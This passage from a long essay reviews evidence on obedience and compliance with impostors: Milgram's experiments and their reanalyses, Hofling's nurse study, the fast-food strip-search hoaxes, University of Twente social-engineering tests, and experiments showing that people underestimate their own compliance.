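A participant could also have believed the shocks were real but trusted Yale to prevent serious harm. Orne and Holland saw this as a reason not to generalise from the experiments. They argued that a secretary would soon resign if her employer kept telling her to tear up a finished letter and retype it, although Orne's volunteers had torn up their own work for hours.

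Orne and Holland acknowledged that trust of this kind also exists outside laboratories. People drive away from a garage without checking the brakes and take the pills a doctor gives them. An impostor who looks like the person in charge relies on this trust. If Milgram's participants obeyed because they trusted the experimenter, his results are poor evidence about cruelty, but they help explain why people follow someone who seems responsible for what happens.

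### Milgram's reply

Milgram answered in 1972 with the results of a questionnaire he had sent to his participants. 56% said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24% said they had had doubts but thought he probably was. Only about 2% had been certain he was not. Milgram also scorned the suggestion that participants had faked their distress for the experimenter's benefit, comparing it to saying that haemophiliacs bleed to keep their doctors busy.

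The questionnaire is hard to reconcile with Holland's finding that three quarters did not really believe. Holland's participants were different people, and he pressed them for their doubts in person, whereas Milgram's only had to tick a box. Someone who thinks "this is probably a real shock, but it can't be as bad as it sounds" could be counted as a believer or a doubter, depending on how the researcher asks.

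The participants who secretly used the lowest switch are better evidence for Milgram. Someone who was sure that nobody was getting shocks had no reason to spare the learner or lie to the experimenter about it, so at least some people took the danger seriously. However, these participants avoided the higher shocks, and those who kept raising the voltage may have been less convinced.

### The archives

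Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata used the same questionnaires to compare participants' answers with the shocks they gave, but the analysis remained unpublished. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues found it in the archive and reported it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* (2019). In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, participants who fully believed the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average than the rest. If belief and obedience were unrelated, this would happen in 18 or more variations by chance only about once in 190 times.

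PsyPost (2019) reported that the analysis covered 656 people, of whom 56% defied the experimenter, and that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy him. Figures in Milgram's book suggest a smaller difference. He reported that 62.5% of the defiant participants and 47.9% of the obedient ones fully believed the shocks were real, which implies that about 38% of full believers obeyed to the end, compared with about 52% of everyone else. PsyPost's ratio probably compares odds, or compares believers only with people who firmly doubted.

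Gina Perry, who led the reanalysis, takes it to show that participants used common sense to judge whether the learner was in pain and acted accordingly. Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024), in *True believers*, reply that general disbelief cannot easily explain how participants behaved or what they reported about the experience. In Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they add that obedient and disobedient participants reported similar levels of belief. This description is fair if believers include those who thought the shocks were probably real, in which case 74% of the obedient and 85% of the defiant were believers. Russell (2024), after reviewing the wider controversy, considers the experiments highly unethical but methodologically valid.

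Both sides rely on what participants wrote after learning that the shocks were fake. By then, men who had gone to 450 volts had a strong reason to remember doubting the shocks, because doubt made them look less cruel, while men who had refused to continue had a reason to remember believing in them, because belief made their refusal more admirable. These motives could produce Perry's pattern even if belief had no effect on anyone's behaviour.

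Timing could also explain why participants who believed the shocks were real obeyed less often. Someone who stopped at 150 volts never heard the learner fall silent or saw the experimenter ignore the silence. Those who continued had more time to notice that something was wrong with the story, so continuing may have caused their doubts. The questionnaires can establish this correlation, but they cannot show that belief made people stop.

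It is hard to argue that disbelief explains all the obedience. More than a third of the participants who said they had fully believed the shocks were real still continued to the highest level, though those who obeyed had a strong incentive to claim afterwards that they had seen through the deception.

Recordings made just after the sessions avoid the problem of memory, but in them participants were talking to the man who had played the experimenter and ordered the shocks. The sociologists Hollander and Turowetz listened to 91 of these conversations. According to the British magazine The Psychologist, just under 60% of the 46 obedient participants said at least once that they had been following instructions, and around 10% said they had been fulfilling a contract. Most participants said they doubted that anyone had been seriously harmed. But the experimenter had told worried participants that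 there would be no permanent damage, and a participant could repeat this assurance and still have believed that the screams were real.

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a more recent archival study, in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings to see whether participants carried out the memory test properly. For each shock, the participant, acting as teacher, had to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants did all this throughout. They left out or spoiled at least one step in 48.4% of the sequences, most often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. Those who later refused to continue broke the rules in 30.6% of the sequences they completed.

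Part of this gap may arise because the quitters left early. Both groups followed the rules well while the learner was quiet, and that early stage makes up more of a short session. The rule-breaking is also unclear evidence about belief, since teachers might run the memory test carelessly because they think it is a sham or because they are desperate to get through it and stop hearing the screams. Kaposi and Sumeghy accept that the tapes do not reveal motives. The tapes do show that the experimenter rarely corrected anyone, so a participant could have noticed that he cared little about the memory test.

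### When everyone knows it is pretend

Some psychologists avoided the question of belief by telling participants that nothing was real. In 1972 Don Mixon had people act out Milgram's experiment as a role-play. He found that whether they generally obeyed or refused depended on how clearly the script indicated that the learner was in danger. People refused when the safeguards had plainly failed and continued when the safeguards plainly held. Daniel Geller's role-played versions, published in 1978, gave results broadly in line with Milgram's.

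Mixon concluded that Milgram's script left participants unsure whether they were doing serious harm. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience to Authority "Relationship" Condition* quotes his view that this uncertainty was why they became so upset. They could hear a man in pain, but the expert beside them and everything they knew about experiments suggested that he was safe. This describes participants better than saying they believed the setup or saw through it, and it explains how someone could tremble and still press the switch.

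In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) removed the uncertainty about what participants believed by using a virtual learner whom nobody could mistake for a real person. They put 34 people in a room with images projected on its walls and told them to give shocks to a computer-generated woman. Twenty-three participants could see her, and she protested, at one point shouting that she did not want to continue. The other 11 saw her only for a moment at the start and then received her answers as text, with no protests.

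All 11 people in the text group gave the full 20 shocks, as did 17 of the 23 who could see her (74%). With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is wide, from about 52% to 90%. The team excluded from the results a participant who stopped after five shocks, and counting that person would lower the figure to 71%. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11 in the text group.

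The participants who could see the woman reacted as if she mattered. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 near the end. When she failed to answer the 28th question, they waited a median of 23 seconds before calling the answer incorrect, compared with seven seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question out again. Two others had stressed the correct answers to help her. Some said they had to keep reminding themselves that nothing was really happening.

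Heart rate and hesitation are poor evidence that Milgram's participants believed the shocks were real, because people can be shaken by a scene they know is fake. This may also be why AI-box players find a typed conversation so exhausting.

Slater's completion rate is close to Milgram's, but the two experiments put different pressures on participants. The virtual woman protested less violently than Milgram's learner, which should have made it easier to continue. Slater's experimenter also kept reminding people that they could stop whenever they wanted, which should have made it easier to leave. Nobody knows how far these differences cancelled out.

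Even if obedience rates matched perfectly, that would not show that role-play predicts what people do when they believe the shocks are real, because people counted as obedient may have quite different reasons for continuing. Someone who knows the learner is virtual may continue because stopping seems silly, while someone who thinks he is hurting a man may be afraid to defy the experimenter.

Even if role-players obeyed at the same rate as Milgram's participants, that would not prove that his participants were only performing. The questionnaires suggest that some were, because those who doubted the shocks were real obeyed more often. But performing cannot explain why full believers went to the end, unless many of them misreported what they had thought. Disbelief probably raised Milgram's obedience rates by an unknown amount but does not fully explain them. Role-play seems more useful for finding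 out which conditions raise or lower obedience, as in Mixon's experiments, than for estimating how many people would obey.

Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, tried to make role-play more convincing. They used 14 professional actors, who developed characters with a director before going through versions of Milgram's experiment without knowing everything that would happen. There were five conditions with about three actors in each, too few to estimate an obedience rate.

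### Burger's replication and later ones

Ethics committees now forbid a full repetition with real participants. Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, ran a limited version in 2006 and published it in 2009. He screened out people who might find the experience too distressing, told the rest repeatedly that they could leave and keep their payment, and ended every session at 150 volts because that is where the learner first demands to be released. In Milgram's version with spoken protests, 33 of 40 participants had continued beyond that point, and 26 of those 33 had continued to the highest voltage.

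In Burger's main condition, 28 of 40 people, or 70%, were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's. The samples are too small to support the usual summary, repeated in Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*, that obedience was "only slightly lower" than in the 1960s. If the true rates were the same, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five, and the data are compatible with anything from a small rise to a fall of around 30 percentage points. When Burger added an actor who refused at 90 volts, 63% still continued, so a single refuser had much less effect than Milgram's two. But Burger's refuser stopped before the learner had demanded to leave.

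If Burger's participants had behaved like Milgram's after 150 volts, about 55% of them would have reached 450. This figure is a projection, because Burger's sessions stopped at 150 volts. Elms (2009), who had worked with Milgram on the first experiments, recalls that he and Milgram competed to predict which participants would obey. They learned to recognise points after which a given person was likely to continue to the end, but their predictions were never fully accurate. A session that stops at 150 volts can measure whether people override one request to be released, but not whether they would continue through the learner's screams and later silence.

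Grzyb and Doliński, who work in Poland, used a similar shortened procedure with 80 people. Half played the usual part of the teacher, and the other half first spent about eight minutes actually teaching the learner the material. In the usual version, 36 of 40 participants pressed all ten switches, compared with 31 of the 40 who had taught the learner. The difference could easily be due to chance. Those who had taught him needed more prods, which is slight evidence that a few minutes of cooperation made them more reluctant.

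To reduce stress, Grzyb and Doliński removed the learner's final cry to be let out, which Burger's participants had to ignore. The 90% in the usual version is therefore not evidence that obedience has risen since Burger's study.

The authority's scientific standing may matter less than Milgram assumed. In *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025), people who thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test obeyed as readily as those who thought it was science. This counts against the idea that people obeyed out of devotion to research. It is less of a problem for Orne and Holland's argument, since people might also expect a marketing company not to electrocute its volunteers. *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) reports another recent experiment, in which people obeyed a woman in charge as often as a man.

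At the end of Grzyb and Doliński's sessions, a clinical psychologist checked whether the participants had believed in the shocks, and none of the 80 expressed any doubt. Their belief may have been stronger than in Holland's study, because the researchers had turned away students and graduates of the social sciences and anyone who seemed to know about psychological experiments, and the sessions ended before the most implausible part. But Orne's "pact of ignorance" may have applied here too, since the psychologist was working for the researchers who had set up the deception.

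## Impostors in hospitals, restaurants and offices

Milgram's participants knew they were in an experiment, but people who get an order during an ordinary shift have much less reason to suspect a test. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published a study of nurses who thought they were dealing with a real doctor and patient.

### A telephone order for an overdose

A man telephoned each nurse on her ward, introduced himself as a doctor she had never met, and told her to give a patient a drug, which was really a placebo. The drug was not on the hospital's approved list, and the dose exceeded the safe daily maximum. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, says that at least 95% of the nurses complied, although the order broke hospital protocol.

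*Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships (Hofling et al., 1966)*, a student's summary by Ritchie (2013), reports that the study covered three hospitals. In two of them, 22 nurses got the call and 21 complied (95%, with a 95% confidence interval from 77% to just under 100%). In the third, the researchers only asked nurses what they would do. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* notes that the caller followed a script and a fixed rule for ending the conversation, so all the nurses faced much the same pressure.

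About half of the nurses who complied had noticed that the dose was too high, so the 95% compliance rate reflects both deference and failure to notice the error. But noticing made little difference. Only one nurse refused, so even if she had noticed the overdose, about nine in ten of the nurses who noticed it still went ahead.

The nurses' rate of compliance is well above the two thirds in the best-known versions of Milgram's experiment, but their task was easier. Nobody protested to them, whereas Milgram's participants heard the learner demand to be let out. The nurses also had more to fear from refusing. As the technology site Gizmodo points out, they might have lost their jobs, and they had reason to think that withholding the drug could do as much harm as giving it. Milgram's participants could stop without any risk to the learner.

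The order may not have seemed very strange either. Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of revision cards for psychology students, reports that 15 of the 21 obedient nurses could recall similar incidents. The cards also note that Hofling's nurses had no chance to consult each other, as they normally would have.

### The same order with a familiar drug

In 1977 Rank and Jacobson published a second version of the experiment. Their caller ordered an overdose of Valium, a sedative that nurses knew well, and the nurses were free to talk to their colleagues. Two of the 18 nurses obeyed, according to the revision cards. That is 11%, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 35%.

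The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the two studies do not show what caused it. JoVE attributes it to nurses being able to discuss the order with others. Simply Psychology emphasises the nurses' knowledge of the drug, which let them justify a refusal by telling the doctor what an overdose would do to the patient. Rank and Jacobson changed both conditions at once. To separate them, researchers would need one group of nurses who could consult colleagues about an unfamiliar drug and another who had to decide alone about Valium.

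The two conditions may also work best together. A nurse who asks a colleague about a drug neither of them knows may learn only that the colleague would trust the doctor too. If the drug is Valium, which both know, either nurse can spot the error, and the other can support her when she challenges the doctor.

Simply Psychology takes the different results as a sign that Hofling's study has low reliability, meaning that repeating it under similar conditions does not give similar results. That criticism seems misplaced, because the conditions differed. Hofling's result may be a fair estimate of how often nurses would obey a dangerous order when alone with a drug they have never used, but it is a poor estimate for nurses in general, who mostly work with familiar drugs and with other people nearby.

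### The restaurant hoaxes

From 1994 to 2004, a man telephoned restaurants and shops across the United States, claimed to be a police officer investigating a theft, and told managers to strip-search an employee, which many did. CBS News' 2004 report *Strip-Search Hoaxer* adds that he sometimes posed as a company official instead and that his targets included most of the big fast-food chains.

The best-documented call is the one to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004. Acree (2009) set out the facts for the Kentucky Court of Appeals in the resulting lawsuit, *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn*. The caller told an assistant manager that an employee had stolen a purse, and gave a description that she thought fitted an 18-year-old colleague. He said the young woman could either be searched in the office or be arrested and taken to the police station. The managers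 kept her in the office for more than three hours. The assistant manager left her own fiancé, who did not work there, with the young woman for much of that time, and he sexually assaulted her on the caller's instructions.

Two other people refused. A cook spoke to the caller for several minutes, told the assistant manager bluntly that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work. Hours later a maintenance man took the phone, and he and several other employees recognised the call as a fraud. Both men later told the jury they had known from common sense that it was wrong to make an employee undress, according to QSRweb's *McDonald's opens defense in strip-search trial* (2007).

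The fiancé went to prison for complying, and the assistant manager lost her job and was convicted of a misdemeanour. In other cases the authorities disagreed about whether managers were offenders or victims. CBS News reports that a court in Texas fined a Burger King manager $500, while police in Massachusetts decided not to charge the managers there because they saw them as victims too. Police charged a Florida man over the Mount Washington call, but a jury acquitted him in 2006, and the caller's identity remains unproven.

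The people in these cases were not humouring a researcher. The assistant manager believed the caller was a policeman. She had a job and a clean record to lose, but she did not know she was risking them, and refusing a policeman seemed riskier to her than obeying him. High stakes can protect people from an impostor only if they realise that complying is the dangerous option.

The expert witnesses in the lawsuit agreed that the hoaxes worked because people have a strong instinct to obey perceived authority. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the cook and the maintenance man heard the same caller and refused. The assistant manager's training probably played a part too. McDonald's had taught its staff to cooperate with the police, so she had reason to think she was doing her job properly.

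### A list of successes

Nobody knows how many calls the hoaxer made, and estimates of how many succeeded vary. CBS News reports that by April 2004 a private investigator working for a fast-food chain had documented about 70 hoax calls, which he found through lawsuits, newspaper stories and police. He assumed there were more. The Louisville television station WHAS11 cites detectives who counted at least 70 successful hoaxes in as many as 30 states. But Wolfson (2007), in *Ogborn gets $6.1 million in strip-search lawsuit*, says the caller duped managers at "as many as 160" restaurants and stores. The court put the number at McDonald's alone at more than 30.

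CBS News reports that police were slow to connect the calls partly because embarrassed restaurant officials were reluctant to publicise them. During the Kentucky lawsuit, a judge penalised McDonald's for failing to disclose four other hoaxes after he had ordered it to, according to Nation's Restaurant News.

Refusals are harder still to count, since a manager who hangs up on such a caller has little reason to tell the police or a newspaper. Deseret News' *Restaurant falls for strip search prank* (2003) describes a rare exception. A caller persuaded staff at an Applebee's in Utah to search a waitress. Deputies investigating the search found that he had already called two other Applebee's nearby, where employees had dismissed his demands. They learned of these refusals only because the third call had worked.

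One of the three calls succeeded, but this cannot support an estimate of the success rate because the three restaurants came to light because of a success. A sheriff's deputy told the same newspaper that people fall for such calls "more often than not", but she would mostly have heard about the calls that worked. At the other extreme, Overlawyered's *Update on Ogborn v. McDonald's* (2009), a post on a legal blog, claims that the caller would ring dozens of restaurants until he found someone who believed him, but gives no source.

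The known successes are compatible with both views and favour neither. If the caller fooled 70 restaurants, he made about 210 calls if one in three believed him, or about 2,500 if only one in 36 did. Even 2,500 calls over ten years is about five a week, which one man could easily manage. The AI-box games have a similar problem because some wins by gatekeepers go unreported, but the players know how many games they played.

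The list does show that people in dozens of workplaces gave in to the same story, so the assistant manager in Mount Washington was not uniquely gullible.

In the lawsuit, the court also held that the evidence supported the jury's view that proper training or warning would have prevented the hoaxes from working again, and that McDonald's had deliberately told its managers nothing. In a statement reproduced in ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, however, the company said that it had warned managers and told them to report such calls to the local police. Both accounts could be partly true if only some restaurants got a warning. Managers may also forget a warning. *McDonald's Strip Search Scam*, a set of podcast notes and so a weak source, mentions an assistant manager in Iowa who had read a memo about the hoax a month before the call and forgotten it.

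### Keys and software at a Dutch university

Jan-Willem Bullée and his colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tested whether warnings help people resist impostors. They played the impostor themselves or had students do it, and counted both refusals and successes.

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment*, 31 "offenders" visited 118 employees in their offices and used a prepared story to ask for their office keys. Half of the employees, chosen at random, had received a warning about social engineering beforehand. Of those without a warning, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those with one. With groups of roughly equal size, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction is about 8 to 43 percentage points.

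Half of the offenders also presented themselves as having some authority, but this made no significant difference. Hofling's caller and the restaurant hoaxer had both claimed a high position, whereas at a university an ordinary-looking visitor apparently needed only a plausible reason.

Bullée's doctoral research included 162 visits of this kind, according to University of Twente's *Experimental social engineering* (2017). The face-to-face attacks had an overall success rate of 59%, and people often handed over a whole set of keys, including those to their home and car, University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) reports. Someone who thought about what a stranger could do with the keys would presumably remove the car key first, which suggests that the many people who didn't never saw the request as a risk.

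The telephone experiment tested how long a warning stays effective. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues describe how four students rang 48 researchers in one university building on an ordinary Monday. The callers said the researcher's computer was sending spam and offered to help fix it by having the researcher download and run a program. This imitated a common fraud in which callers pretend to be from Microsoft. Some research groups had received a warning one week earlier and others two weeks earlier. The warning was an emailed leaflet on how scammers work and a card holder printed with a reminder to check all requests.

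| Warning | Installed the software | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or none recalled | 12 of 26 | 46% | 27% to 67% |
| One week before | 1 of 11 | 9% | 0.2% to 41% |
| Two weeks before | 6 of 11 | 55% | 23% to 83% |

The warning appeared very effective after a week and useless after two. Bullée and colleagues conclude that such campaigns reduce vulnerability only in the short term, and their tests found significant differences between the one-week group and each of the others. But the groups were small, and an exact test, which suits small samples better, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for both comparisons, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result suggests that the effect of warnings fades quickly, but it doesn't show how often to repeat them.

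The results are also uncertain because the researchers asked people after each call whether they remembered the warning, and counted those who did not as unwarned. People who ignored the leaflet may also be less careful with callers, so including them in the comparison group could make the warning look more effective than it was. The figures therefore describe the effect of a warning that people remember, which is probably larger than the effect of sending one.

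Because of this sorting, all 11 people in the two-week group remembered the leaflet, yet six of them installed the software, so simple forgetting cannot explain the result. Bullée and colleagues suggest that the leaflet was too abstract to come to mind during the call, or that people thought it applied to someone more vulnerable. An employee may know that scammers telephone people and still not think of it while a friendly caller is helping her with her computer.

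Reports of the real fraud give a much lower figure. Of the 1,099 people who complained about it to the Dutch Fraud Help Desk between January and September 2015, 154 (14%) had paid. But paying is a later step than installing a program, and the people who complain are not a fair sample of those called, because many who hang up never report it and some who pay are too ashamed to. Only the experiment recorded the outcome of every call in which someone answered and heard the story.

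### Role, routine and the chance to check

In each of these cases, the request looked like part of the target's job. Nurses carry out doctors' orders, and the restaurant staff had learned to cooperate with police. A lawyer who had defended about 20 fast-food franchisees told CBS News that managers naturally want to help once they believe an officer or a superior is on the phone. An AI-box gatekeeper's only task is to refuse, so the game is weak evidence of how an employee whose usual duty is to be helpful would respond.

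JoVE reports that a 1995 study of nurses by Krackow and Blass found that those who had refused to comply with an order felt more personally responsible than those who had complied. Feeling responsible may lead nurses to refuse, but nurses may also describe their responsibility differently afterwards depending on whether they challenged the doctor or gave in.

Routine makes a false request harder to notice. Bullée (2017), in *Social Engineering*, attributes his results to the mental shortcuts people use to make decisions, which usually work well. Most people who say they have come to fix a computer are telling the truth. An employee who treated them all as thieves would avoid a rare loss but regularly inconvenience honest people.

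There is less evidence on time pressure. Bullée's telephone callers asked for only two or three minutes, and a nurse on a busy ward may have had little time to look up an unfamiliar drug, but neither study compared hurried people with people who had time to think. The Mount Washington call lasted for hours, so a lack of time cannot explain why nobody exposed it sooner. The caller may have kept people from stopping to think by staying on the line and constantly giving them something to do.

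Checking with someone else looks like the most promising protection, given the low compliance rate in Rank and Jacobson's study, but having colleagues nearby is not enough. At least four employees entered the office in Mount Washington during the call. Each person the assistant manager brought in heard the story from her or the caller, so they had no independent way to test it. The cook objected but did not ring the police, and the search continued after he left. A deputy in Utah advised restaurant workers who doubted a call to ring the police department back themselves and ask for an officer to come, which does not rely on judging how the caller sounds.

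## How people predict their own compliance

People who hear about the restaurant hoaxes may think, "I would never agree to that." The AI-box players who lost had thought much the same. Researchers can test such predictions by making an unwelcome request to one group and asking another group how they would respond to it.

### Handing over a phone

Police in the United States can search someone without a warrant if the person freely agrees. A judge may later have to decide whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) suspected that outsiders overestimate how free people feel to refuse.

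Researchers paid 203 students $5 each to come to a laboratory at a university in the north-eastern United States. The experimenters were also students and wore ordinary clothes. They asked 103 of the participants to unlock their phones and hand them over, saying only that they needed to take the phone out of the room for a moment "to check for some things". If a participant asked for more detail, the experimenter mentioned a list of illegal apps. The other 100 participants met the same experimenters but only read about the request and said how they would respond.

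Of the 103 people asked to hand over their phones, 100 (97.1%) did. Only 27.6% of those who imagined being asked said they would, and 14.1% thought a reasonable person would. Although half of the participants kept sensitive information such as passwords on their phones, 56 people complied without hesitating, and only two expressed any unease or objection.

Participants also rated how free they felt, or would feel, to refuse. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.28 among those who received the request and 4.14 among those who imagined it. This difference is modest compared with the 69-percentage-point gap between predicted and actual compliance. It may also overstate the pressure people felt at the time, because they gave their ratings after handing over their phones and may have reported more pressure to avoid seeming careless.

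Some students may have complied because they thought refusing would cost them their payment. In a second experiment, Sommers and Bohns asked both groups about this and got similar answers, so this concern cannot explain why one group complied so much more often than the other predicted. They also told half of the participants that they had the right to refuse and would still be paid. With this notice, 83.0% of people handed over an unlocked phone, compared with 90.4% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that such notices are useless, since the data are compatible with anything from a rise in compliance of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 20.

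Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, repeated the comparison with a request to read the search history on people's phones. 27% predicted that they would agree, and 92% did. The gap also appeared when they asked to search bags, and when they used a more representative sample and paid people for accurate predictions. These checks are useful but come from the same two researchers. Bohns told Cornell University's news service that two weeks passed before anyone refused to hand over a phone (Greco, 2024, *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent*).

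Other teams have found similar gaps with different kinds of pressure. Sommers and Bohns cite a 2001 experiment in which 68% of about 200 people predicted that they would refuse to answer at least one sexually harassing question in a job interview. None of the people who actually faced the questions refused. They also cite a 2015 experiment in which half of the participants expected to confront someone who made a homophobic insult, but nobody did.

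The evidence about real police searches is less clear. Over six months in 2006, Los Angeles police recorded asking 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and all but three agreed. Sommers and Bohns asked 99 people online to guess the number who agreed, and offered a $1 bonus for guesses within three of it. The average guess was equivalent to 65% of drivers, and the median to 80%. But the Los Angeles figure is unusually high. In other studies they cite, the consent rate was between 85% and 90%, and the median guess was only slightly below that range.

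### What askers expect of strangers

Bohns had already found that people who make requests are too pessimistic about the answer. Flynn and Lake (Bohns's former name) reported in *If you need help, just ask* (2008) that people underestimated by as much as 50% how likely others were to agree to a direct request for help. In two of the experiments, the researchers produced the error by having people take the role of either the person asking or the potential helper.

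*(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others* (Bohns, 2016) reports on studies in which participants made requests of more than 14,000 strangers. On average, participants underestimated compliance by 48%, so if 50 people in 100 would agree, an asker would predict about 26. Some requests were harmless, such as borrowing a phone, while others were slightly unethical, such as asking strangers to lie for the asker or vandalise a library book.

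In the library-book experiment, some askers could offer the stranger a dollar to deface the book. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why "Yes" Is More Powerful Than "No"* reports that strangers were just as likely to do it without payment. Being able to offer money made the askers more confident and their predictions much more accurate. They seem to have assumed that people need a reason to say yes, but most of those who agreed would have done so unpaid.

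These askers' pessimism shows that people can make this error even when they are not defending their own image. It does not directly show that people misjudge themselves, because the askers were predicting what others would do.

### Orders that people expect to disobey

People who predict their own behaviour may also want to appear principled. In *To defy or not to defy*, Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) presented people with a request that would have made this desire strong.

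A stern, formally dressed experimenter at VU University in Amsterdam asked students to name a few fellow students. He told them about an experiment in Rome that had cut six people off from sight and sound. All six had panicked, he said, and the researchers had ignored two who asked to stop. He wanted to repeat the experiment in Amsterdam and asked each student to write an enthusiastic message urging the fellow students they had named to take part, without mentioning the harmful effects. He left them alone for three minutes to think and another seven to write, in a room with forms for reporting him anonymously to an ethics committee.

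Of 149 participants, 76.5% wrote the message and did not report the experimenter. Another nine wrote it and then reported him, so 83% wrote it in total. When 138 other students read a description of the experiment, only 3.6% said they would obey. Almost two thirds expected to report the experimenter, whereas 9.4% of the participants did.

The students who made predictions were too optimistic about both themselves and their peers. Only 18.8% of them thought the average student at their university would obey, although most participants did, and even fewer expected to obey themselves. A wish to look good may explain why their predictions for themselves were lower, but not why so many were wrong about the average student.

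Bocchiaro and colleagues excluded 11 people who had been suspicious about the study. Even if all 11 had refused, 71% of the full sample would have obeyed without reporting the experimenter. A more serious problem is that the reporting forms are hard to miss in a written description, while a participant busy with a difficult message could overlook them. This may explain part of the gap between predicted and actual reporting, but it cannot explain the gap in refusal, because the experimenters had told every participant that they could withdraw at any time without penalty.

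Milgram also gave 14 Yale seniors studying psychology a detailed description of his experiment and asked them to predict how 100 Americans of various ages and occupations would behave. On average, they estimated that 1.2 of the 100 would go to the maximum of 450 volts, and no estimate was higher than three. In the experiment, 26 of 40 participants (65%) did. Psychiatrists were no more accurate. Milgram recalled in *The Perils of Obedience* that they predicted most people would stop by 150 volts and about one in a thousand would reach the maximum.

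The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecasters, because they had to assume the shocks were real, while some of Milgram's participants doubted it. But even among participants who said they fully believed the shocks were real, the obedience rate was about 38%, around 30 times what the Yale students expected.

Bocchiaro and colleagues argue that asking people to imagine a complex and unfamiliar situation is a poor substitute for observing them in one. That seems right for estimating how many people will comply. Acting out a situation may work better than reading about it, since Geller's role-played versions of Milgram's experiment gave results broadly similar to the original.

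### Why refusing looks easier than it is

Bohns argues that many people comply because saying no to someone's face is awkward. A refusal suggests that the request is improper or that the person making it can't be trusted, which embarrasses both people. People who only imagine being asked for their phone think about whether they want to hand it over, and give too little weight to how it would feel to refuse in person.

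Some evidence supports this. Sommers and Bohns note that people agreed less often to requests made by flyer or email, and that fewer of Milgram's participants obeyed orders given by telephone. They also describe an experiment in which students said how willing they would be to dance on stage in front of others. Students were more willing in advance than on the day of the performance, but those who had just watched a frightening film predicted their reluctance better, apparently because already being anxious helped them imagine being anxious later.

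Respect for authority is another possible explanation, and it probably contributed in Milgram's and Bocchiaro's experiments. It fits less well with strangers who agreed to deface a library book for someone with no authority over them.

People may also comply out of habit. Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask people waiting for a photocopier to let them go first. Giving the empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked as well as saying they were in a rush. An experimenter who wants a phone "to check for some things" gives a similarly empty reason. Greco reports that people who received Sommers and Bohns's later requests described acting more mindlessly than others had predicted. Habit would also explain why more than half of the students in the first phone experiment complied without hesitating, which does not suggest that they were struggling with embarrassment.

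Bocchiaro's participants had time to reflect and wrote their messages while the experimenter was out of the room, so neither habit nor immediate embarrassment fully explains the Dutch results. But they knew he would return, and a student who had written nothing would have had to explain why.

Failure to imagine the awkwardness seems to explain only part of the error. In one of the later search experiments, Greco reports, 95% of participants complied. People who had only imagined the request guessed 44%, while those who had just received it guessed 67%. Experiencing the request improved people's guesses, but they were still much too low. Some of those who complied may have thought they were unusually weak, since they could not see nearly everyone else doing the same.

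### When people expect too much compliance

Roghanizad and Bohns (2017), in *Ask in person*, found that people underestimated how often strangers would agree to a request face to face, but overestimated how often they would agree by email. The askers knew they were honest and did not realize how suspicious an email from a stranger would look. An impostor is therefore less persuasive by email than in person, although he can reach many more people.

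People sometimes refuse orders given face to face. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying Unjust Authority*, ordered participants to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever he failed at a task. Only 30% followed the orders to insult him, and the majority refused at some point, so a confident prediction of refusal would usually have been right. The gradual escalation gave participants many chances to stop, but Milgram's participants also had many chances, and most of those in his best-known versions continued to the end.

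### What a prediction of refusal is worth

The phone and message experiments limit how often people who predict refusal could be right. In the first phone experiment, 72.4% of those who imagined the request expected to refuse, but only 2.9% of those who received it did. If the two groups were alike, at most 4% of the predictions of refusal (2.9 of every 72.4) could have come true, and only if everyone who refused would have predicted it.

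| Request | Expected to resist | Resisted | Highest share of those predictions that could be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked phone, first experiment | 72.4% | 2.9% | 4% |
| Unlocked phone, no notice | 87.8% | 9.6% | 11% |
| Unlocked phone, with notice of the right to refuse | 69.6% | 17.0% | 24% |
| Search history on a phone | 73% | 8% | 11% |
| Message recruiting for a harmful experiment | 96.4% | 23.5% | 24% |

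The last row counts everyone who refused to write the message or reported the experimenter. These limits are approximate because the groups were small, but a prediction of refusal could not have been right much more than a quarter of the time in any of the experiments.

People who predict they would refuse a request may still be more likely to refuse it than people who predict they would agree. These experiments can't show whether that is true, because the people who made predictions never received the request. Sommers and Bohns kept the groups separate partly because making a prediction could change how people then responded.

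A confident promise to refuse is therefore weak evidence when choosing a guard or an employee to protect something valuable. A survey asking staff how they would respond to an imaginary impostor is also weak evidence, because it could badly understate how many would comply.

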